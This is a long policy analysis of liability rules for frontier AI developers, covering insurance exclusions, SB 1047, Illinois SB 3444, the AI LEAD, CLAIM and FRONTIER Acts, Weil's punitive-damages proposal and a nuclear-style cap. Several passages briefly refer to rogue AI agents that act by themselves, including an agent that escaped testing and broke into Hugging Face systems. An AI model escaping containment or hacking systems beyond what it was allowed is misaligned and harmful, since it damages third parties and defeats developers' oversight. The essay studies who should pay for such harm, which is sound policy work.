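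In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most businesses hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

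Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, which could lead to disputes over whether insurers have to pay. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over explicit exclusions too, now that companies use AI for everything from marketing to screening job applicants. For example, if an employee uses a chatbot to polish a libelous advertisement, the company and its insurer could disagree about whether the libel arose out of AI.

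Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI more than developers, but they could still put pressure on developers. A hospital that has lost its insurance for AI mistakes may ask the developer to agree to cover the resulting losses, and a developer that agrees has a direct reason to prevent the mistakes.

Going without insurance can make a developer more careful. An uninsured developer that can afford a $500 million judgment bears the whole cost, so it has the full incentive to take care. The lack of insurance mainly hurts victims of companies that can't pay. California law forbids insurance for some payments, including civil penalties and restitution that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law. If the state wins such penalties against OpenAI, the company will have to pay them itself.

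### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic told investors on October 26 that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic kept the warning when it amended its registration statement on November 10, according to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs.

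Companies list many unlikely events as risks, and Anthropic wrote "may", so this isn't an estimate of how much damage its models could do. But the claim about insurers' capacity is plausible. At the end of 2024, American property and casualty insurers together had a little over $1 trillion in surplus, the money left after setting aside enough for expected claims. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of that surplus, which also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure.

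Insurers' expertise in AI risk may improve faster than their capacity to cover it. They can learn from incident reports and outside evaluations, and they could use some of the risk information that developers now have to publish. But better information doesn't give an insurer enough money to cover a $1 trillion loss.

Smaller policies can still encourage some precautions. An insurer that covers the first $1 billion of damage has good reason to ask how a developer contains its agents, and better containment might also prevent a much larger accident. But the insurer has little reason to demand expensive protection against the rarest disasters. In the earlier example, the $2 billion precaution cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, which would save an insurer with $1 billion at stake only $5 million a year.

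## What liability rules have been proposed for frontier developers?

Most proposals would reduce what a victim has to prove. One proposal would make developers pay in advance for catastrophes whose damages nobody could pay afterwards. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them. The European Union had dropped one AI liability law and was about to apply another.

Some people in Washington who otherwise resist regulating AI support liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. For example, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main federal hacking statute requires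 proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself.

| Design | What triggers liability | Who pays | What the victim must prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statutory duty of care | Carelessness about risks the statute covers | The developer | Carelessness, causation and damage |
| Presumption after a broken safety rule | Breaking the rule | The company that broke it | The breach and the damage; the company must disprove the rest |
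| Product liability | A defect in the design or warnings | The maker, and sometimes businesses that use the model | The defect, causation and damage |
| Strict liability for dangerous activity | Harm from the activity | Whoever carries it out | Causation and damage |
| Compulsory insurance | Doing the risky work at all | The developer through premiums, then the insurer | Whatever the underlying rule requires |

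### A duty of care written into law

A statute could establish that developers owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their models might foreseeably harm. In the hypothetical hospital case, this would settle whether the developer owed a duty, but not the harder questions of whether it was careless and whether its carelessness caused the harm.

The best argument for this design is that courts already know how to apply it, and the standard can rise without a new law as safeguards improve. But "reasonable care" gives a developer little guidance when the industry has few settled precautions, and courts may take years to fill in the details. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that courts, which can rule only on the cases in front of them, may be slow to respond.

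California came close to adopting a duty of care in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

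The bill would also have had courts consider how good a company's safety plan was, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with plans for similarly powerful models. A vague plan would therefore have made a company look worse in court, whereas SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their plans vague. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models even though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

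Senators have since revived the idea in the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Developers would then have to show their precautions before an accident. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

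A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents. Stanciuc says it would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it provides for both criminal and civil liability and also covers the operators of agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and many fellow Republicans.

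### Presumptions against a company that breaks the rules

The developer usually has the evidence about what went wrong inside a model. Under a presumption of causation, the developer has to produce it. If the victim shows that the developer broke a safety rule, the developer loses unless it can prove that the breach didn't cause the harm.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. Courts would have presumed that a company's breach of a legal duty caused an AI's output if the duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and the breach had probably influenced the output. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach if they refused. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because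 it didn't expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

How well a presumption works depends on the safety rules behind it, and it works better when a regulator writes them. If California attached a presumption to SB 53, a developer that broke its own framework would have much more trouble in court, but its lawyers would have another strong reason to keep the framework vague.

### Treating a model as a product

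The most developed product liability proposal in the United States is the *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin. It would let victims hold a developer liable on four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, a broken warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

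The warranty route matters most for safety charters. The bill defines a warranty as any material statement, promise or description relating to the product. A victim would have to show that the product didn't live up to the promise and that this caused the harm. The text doesn't require the victim to have read the promise or bought anything. So if OpenAI wrote that a model reliably refuses to help build cyberweapons, and the model helped build one, a victim of the resulting attack might be able to sue over that statement. A promise about how OpenAI monitors its staff's experiments would be harder to use, because it describes the company and not the product.

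The bill would also help the hospital's patient. It covers foreseeable misuse and counts financial loss as harm, so it could avoid the California rule against recovering lost income. It is unclear whether the hospital itself could sue, because the definitions count companies as claimants but the clause that creates the right to sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general.

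Under the bill, breaking a safety law would make a product defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Complying with one would be relevant evidence but wouldn't guarantee that the developer wins. This presumption of defect applies to the two routes to liability based on carelessness, where the victim must also show a lack of reasonable care. It is unclear from the bill whether breaking a safety law proves that as well.

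Senator Josh Hawley, one of the sponsors, argues for the bill by comparing AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). The comparison fits a chatbot that harms a child, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly. A victim generally has to show that a product was defective when it was sold or distributed, and OpenAI hadn't released the agents it was testing. Product liability therefore offers little recourse for harm from the experiments that most concern California.

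The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes a narrower bill for state legislatures in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill would classify models trained with 10^26 operations as products under existing state law and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would decide whether a model was defective by considering human control, security and pre-release testing. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto its business customers.

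Europe is further along. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to bring their own laws into line. A victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court must presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
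- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.
- Compensable harm includes medically recognized psychological injury and the loss of personal data.
- A company can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a European hospital couldn't, although the patient's family could. A developer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defense. This defense could matter a lot for frontier models, since developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

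### Strict liability for dangerous activity

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, goes further in *Your AI Breaks It?*, arguing that frontier AI belongs in the same legal category as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, because it too is uncommon and can seriously endanger others even when everyone is careful. Courts could adopt that view without new legislation.

The strongest argument for strict liability is that victims wouldn't have to name a precaution the developer missed, which may be impossible when the developer doesn't know why the model misbehaved. The strongest objection is that "developing AI" is too broad a category. Few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of people use them for harmless work, and courts usually don't apply strict liability to common activities. The comparison with dynamite is more convincing for a narrow activity,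 such as testing agents that can hack.

In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service) on October 7, 2026. This draft, too, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents. That could help people whose systems an escaped agent breaks into, but they would still have to trace the attack to a developer.

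### Compulsory insurance

An insurance mandate ensures that money is available and gives an insurer a reason to inspect the developer, but it doesn't decide who is liable. Weil would scale the required cover to a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard (2026). A more capable model would then cost more to insure, even if it had never hurt anyone.

Trout, who wants an insurance mandate limited to catastrophes, thinks insurance works best if the law either removes the need to prove fault or makes one party exclusively liable. An insurer can then focus on that party's precautions instead of paying to litigate fault.

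Critics of mandatory insurance cite insurers that cut prices to win business, encouraged superficial compliance, or even helped customers hide information. The requirement could also give politicians an excuse not to regulate AI directly. And a developer that can't find an insurer would have to stop, so a few underwriters with little data might effectively ban some projects.

### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

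Under any of these rules, a developer still couldn't pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He proposes to "pull forward" the cost by adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident happens.

In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution halves the 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Because the developer can lose only $300 billion, it has no financial reason to count $3.5 billion of the $5 billion yearly benefit to society.

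Now suppose the same precaution cuts the yearly chance of a warning accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. An extra award of A dollars per accident would save a developer that takes the precaution 0.05 × A a year. For that to equal the missing $3.5 billion, the award must be:

A = $3.5 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = $70 billion

| Developer's expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
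| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster, up to the $300 billion it can lose | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Extra awards for warning accidents | $7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| The precaution itself | $0 | $2 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $7 billion |

Leaving aside ordinary damages for the smaller accidents, the totals now match the cost to society, so the developer takes the precaution. An award of just over $10 billion would have been enough in this case, but a court wouldn't know the cost of every possible precaution. Charging the full amount lets the developer work out which ones are worth buying.

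A developer might instead find a cheap way to prevent only the warning accidents. Suppose a $1 billion filter halved those accidents but did nothing to prevent the disaster. The developer would buy it because it would save $3.5 billion a year in awards, and the public would get half as many warnings.

Weil recognizes this danger and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, since better containment could also stop a much more dangerous agent, but a chatbot's libel probably wouldn't. Under this condition, though, if the filter is the cheapest way to prevent warning accidents, the developer owes no extra damages and again has too little reason to take the precaution that would reduce the risk of disaster.

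### Would a $70 billion award be constitutional?

Current law probably doesn't allow punitive damages far larger than the harm, because the Supreme Court limits them under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down a $2 million award to a man whose new car had lost about $4,000 in value because of an undisclosed repainting. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what penalties the law set for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be valid.

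If the warning accident did $100 million of damage, a $70 billion award would be 700 times that amount. Under a nine-to-one limit, the award could be at most $900 million, which would give the developer only $45 million a year of the missing $3.5 billion incentive.

Weil's proposal has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that potential harm means harm to the plaintiff, and that juries can't punish a company for injuring people outside the case, who would make up most of a catastrophe's victims.

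State law is another obstacle to Weil's formula for punitive damages. California normally allows these damages only when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but the formula would apply to accidents that involve none of these. California also forbids insurance for punitive damages, so a developer couldn't use compulsory insurance to cover the award unless the state changed that rule.

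A legislature could try to avoid these limits by setting the awards itself, as a charge for creating risk instead of a punishment. Courts tend to be more lenient about amounts fixed by statute. The legislature could also send most of the money to the state so that one hospital would not receive $70 billion, but the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply. No court has ruled on a scheme like this.

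### How would a court find the number?

Estimating the harm from a disaster is the easier part. American regulators value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost about $1 trillion.

The probabilities are much harder to estimate. If the precaution cut the chance of a warning accident only from 10 percent to 9 percent, the award would have to be $350 billion, more than the developer has. If it reduced the chance of disaster by a tenth as much as the court thought, the right award would be $7 billion. Nobody can currently measure these probabilities well enough to choose between such figures. General predictions don't help much. Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly covers many kinds of failure, and it doesn't show what effect better monitoring would have on the odds.

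A court might more naturally ask how many accidents like this one occur, on average, for every catastrophe. In the example, there are ten warning accidents for every catastrophe, and each catastrophe leaves $700 billion unpaid, so the amount per accident is again $70 billion. This shortcut works only if precautions reduce the risks of warning accidents and catastrophes in the same proportion.

Judges could use incident logs, safety tests, expert forecasts and the developer's own risk reports. The risk reports would become less useful if companies stopped writing down alarming estimates. A statute could require developers to estimate the risks or have a neutral panel do it, but the government would then be doing much of a regulator's work.

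That is one reason some scholars give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. He is right about the problem, but his most original remedy depends on numbers that a regulator would also struggle to find.

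### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Design | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Duty of care | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, with power to block models | Under discussion in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Liability for hacking by agents | Introduced around October 1, 2026 |
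| AI LEAD Act | Product liability | In committee since September 2025, with no known vote |
| CLAIM Act | Liability despite reasonable care | House discussion draft from October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Product liability | Template for states from July 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Presumed causal link | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Product liability | Adopted; covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

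The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025) and the other bills before Congress will lapse when the session ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects may improve, because Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and his administration holds that existing liability law is enough.

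### Innovation, open weights and small firms

Opponents of stronger liability argue that it would slow useful research. Durbin and Hawley, in the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, reply that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive". That is true, but a particular rule can still discourage a useful project. A better reply is that a government can fund research with wide benefits through grants or prizes, instead of leaving accident victims to subsidize it.

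Small firms have a stronger complaint about the AI LEAD Act, which has no size threshold and defines AI broadly enough to include a simple program that predicts sales. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the bill lets a victim recover the developer's full share from the business that used the model. A small clinic could owe millions because its supplier went bankrupt. This rule would encourage businesses to choose developers that can pay, but it would also favor the largest developers.

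The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids most of this by excluding startups and university researchers and using a computing threshold. Like SB 53, it could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the risk better, but a small company might need expensive tests to find out whether its model crossed it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. Developers can't monitor or recall them, so strict liability might lead developers to stop releasing them, and researchers and small companies would lose tools they rely on. Supporters of liability can answer that developers should take particular care with a release because it can't be reversed. A developer would have a defense if a criminal could have gotten the same help from another free model, because the developer's release then wouldn't have caused the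 harm.

The proposals differ on whether the original developer remains responsible after someone else removes a model's safeguards. Under SB 1047, the developer would have stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone else fine-tuned it using a great deal of computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million. The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill excuse developers only for changes they couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and any developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers might not qualify.

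## Should following safety rules protect a developer from lawsuits?

Some proposals would reduce liability for developers that follow safety rules. This can work if a regulator writes the rules and keeps them current, and if victims can still win when the rules are inadequate. Illinois's SB 3444, which stalled in May 2026, met neither condition. It would have let developers write their own safety plans and then owe nothing for a catastrophe they had carelessly caused. In Congress, the main AI safety bills of 2026 would mostly stop states from regulating developers, rather than victims from suing them.

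### Four versions of the bargain

| Design | What the developer gets | What a victim can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full shield | Immunity, if it meets the conditions | Sue only by proving an exception, such as recklessness |
| Compliance defense | A presumption that it was careful, or a guaranteed win | Under a presumption, prove that the rules weren't good enough |
| Cap with strict liability | A limit on what it pays | Recover up to the cap without proving carelessness |
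| Preemption | Freedom from some state law | Sue, unless the federal law displaces lawsuits too |

Under the usual American rule, obeying a safety regulation is evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. A compliance defense gives compliance more weight. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a risk if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering that risk. The victim can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

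Whether federal law preempts state lawsuits depends on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a man's heart procedure. The US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device blocked his claims, because the medical device statute expressly preempts certain state "requirements," which include duties under negligence law as well as regulations. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm to an injected drug sue its maker, even though federal officials had approved the label. The drug statute had no express preemption clause for prescription drugs.

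### What a developer could do under SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing. It applied to "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

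A developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release.

Under the thresholds, a developer whose careless release seriously injured 99 people could have owed damages to all of them, but if the release had injured one more person, the developer could have owed nothing to any of them. The hospital in the invented example could still have sued, because a human criminal directed the attack and the damage was far below $1 billion.

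The second condition was easy to meet. A developer could have done any of the following and remained immune, as long as it wasn't reckless:

- *Written a weak plan.* The bill listed topics for the protocol but set no minimum standard. For each risk threshold, the developer only had to give examples of what it "may" do.
- *Stopped following the plan after release.* A developer could have promised to monitor its model for misuse and then cut the monitoring staff a month later.
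- *Published nothing about a new model.* The publication duties didn't apply if the developer reasonably foresaw no "material difference" in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated.
- *Signed an agreement instead.* A developer with a similar protocol could have qualified by accepting the EU's safety rules for these models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The bill didn't require it to fix what the agency found.

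Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps experts make a pathogen, but not whether it helps beginners, and a beginner then uses it to kill 200 people. The families might win a negligence case by showing that a careful developer would have run the second test. Under SB 3444 they would lose unless they could prove that the developer knew about the danger and ignored it. A developer that ran the test, got an alarming result and released the model anyway would be at greater legal risk than one that had not run it.

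*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little.

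The Illinois shield could change only Illinois law, so a California resident injured in California could probably still have sued under that state's law. The act would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Companies would then have lost this protection unless the federal rules also provided it.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

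OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its Global Affairs team, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

These arguments support uniform safety rules, which don't require immunity. A uniform rule could just as easily hold developers liable for carelessness. The bill's provision for EU and federal agreements resembles an earlier request from OpenAI. In Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company asked California's governor to let such frameworks count toward compliance with state law.

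Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told Munis that transparency laws shouldn't provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

OpenAI soon changed its emphasis. In a mid-April statement to Politico, it made no argument for immunity and said it wanted to work with Illinois and other states on a consistent safety framework, with penalties similar to California's and New York's. By then Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". An advocacy group, the Secure AI project, said 90 percent of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Hardly anyone likes the sound of an exemption, so the result might have been closer if the question had mentioned that companies would have to follow safety rules in return.

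Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis reports that it would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would have created a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Two other bills from the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would have let victims bring product liability claims against developers.

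The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on May 22 after several deadline extensions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted its transparency law, SB 315, without the liability shield in SB 3444.

### What the federal bills would block

Congress has rejected one very broad form of preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The 2026 proposals are narrower.

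| Proposal | Limits on government | Limits on private lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump America AI Act, March draft | Displaces certain state AI rules but allows stronger protections | None overall; it adds liability for developers |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Displaces some state laws on AI development | None on claims under state common law |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports; restricts how federal agencies can stop a model | Protects licensed safety verifiers, not developers |
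| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Stops states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Sets a high threshold for federal power to block a model | Unclear |

McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the draft Great American AI Act would preserve state common-law remedies, along with state laws on activities from deployment onward. Common law is the law that judges develop case by case, and it includes most negligence claims. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of the state laws it would preempt.

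The US House of Representatives' bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risk, having outsiders check their work, and reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

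A victim could still argue that a developer was careless in containing its agents. The act preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, which should protect negligence claims and California's suit against OpenAI. A claim that a developer failed to warn the public about a catastrophic risk is easier to challenge. The developer could cite *Riegel* and argue that a verdict requiring a warning is a state disclosure rule, although the exception for general laws is a strong counterargument.

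The federal rules would be tougher in some ways than the California law they would displace. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or up to $30 million if it lasted a month. State attorneys general who opted in could sue for those penalties.

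The bill's weaknesses are in timing and coverage. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the bill sets no matching delay for preempting state rules. The ban on state rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model, including companies below the federal threshold of 10^26 operations, so a smaller developer could escape both state and federal rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds that the private market for checking developers' safety work will take years to form.

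The act's liability shield protects the organizations that check developers, not the developers themselves. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so a hospital that lost money could not sue.

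A small testing firm couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe and might not find an insurer willing to cover them. Without protection from lawsuits, few firms might agree to act as verifiers. The government could revoke a careless verifier's license, but that wouldn't compensate anyone who was harmed. A developer could also show a jury its verifier's approval as evidence of care, which would serve as an informal compliance defense.

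Another section would let federal agencies suspend a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, which developers could challenge in court. The section wouldn't affect victims' claims. The bill has been in committee since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Negotiations in the Senate were less advanced. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators' draft would stop states from enforcing laws on certain risks, such as using AI to design biological weapons. If Congress displaced state lawsuits over that danger and let only federal officials enforce the draft's duty of care, victims would lose their state claims without gaining a federal one. A sentence in the bill preserving private claims would prevent this.

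Anthropic has been lobbying for its own bill, which would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would check developers and their models. Anthropic had opposed blocking state AI laws unless Congress first passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

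Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would protect developers from some private lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documentation about how the models work and where they fail. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or use outside professional services, such as a teenager using a chatbot at home.

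Supporters of federal preemption say that different state rules are costly and confusing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces those state rules. The argument is persuasive for paperwork, since three states gain little from requiring three versions of the same incident form. It's weaker for lawsuits, because carmakers and drug companies already sell nationwide under 50 states' liability laws.

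### Bessent refuses a waiver

On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government shouldn't give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point on CNBC a few days later. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident and said the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

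The companies may not have asked for what Bessent refused. Days earlier, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down together, and Bracken reports that this plan included a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver was probably meant to address antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to slow down. Permission to hold such talks wouldn't stop a victim from suing over an escaped agent. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits Bessent's description much better.

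Bessent's refusal to exempt developers also leaves the strength of existing law unchanged. The White House asked Congress in March to displace state AI laws, and negligence law mostly comes from the states. If Congress displaced too much of it, developers would in effect get the exemption Bessent opposes.

### Copying the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry operates under a more demanding bargain. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has four main parts:

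- *Strict liability.* After a serious accident, the government can hold plant operators to a waiver of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.
- *One payer.* The operator's insurance also covers its suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake.
- *Shared insurance.* Each large plant site carries $500 million of cover. If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion.
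- *A cap and a public backstop.* The industry owes nothing above that total. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

PPC Land reports that the insurance pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident was far too small to test the cap.

In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would have strict but limited liability for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. No one else would be liable, and the law would require developers to carry insurance.

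The cap is the main problem. In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution halves the 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer can lose at most $300 billion. Suppose the law caps its liability at $20 billion:

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the precaution | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability without a cap | $3 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Strict liability capped at $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
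| The same cap, plus a fee for the government's share of the risk | $10 billion | $7 billion |

The cap makes the precaution look even less worthwhile to the developer, but the fee reverses this. The government would bear the remaining $980 billion of a disaster, so a fair fee would be $9.8 billion a year without the precaution and $4.9 billion with it. American nuclear operators don't pay the government such a fee for the risk above their cap.

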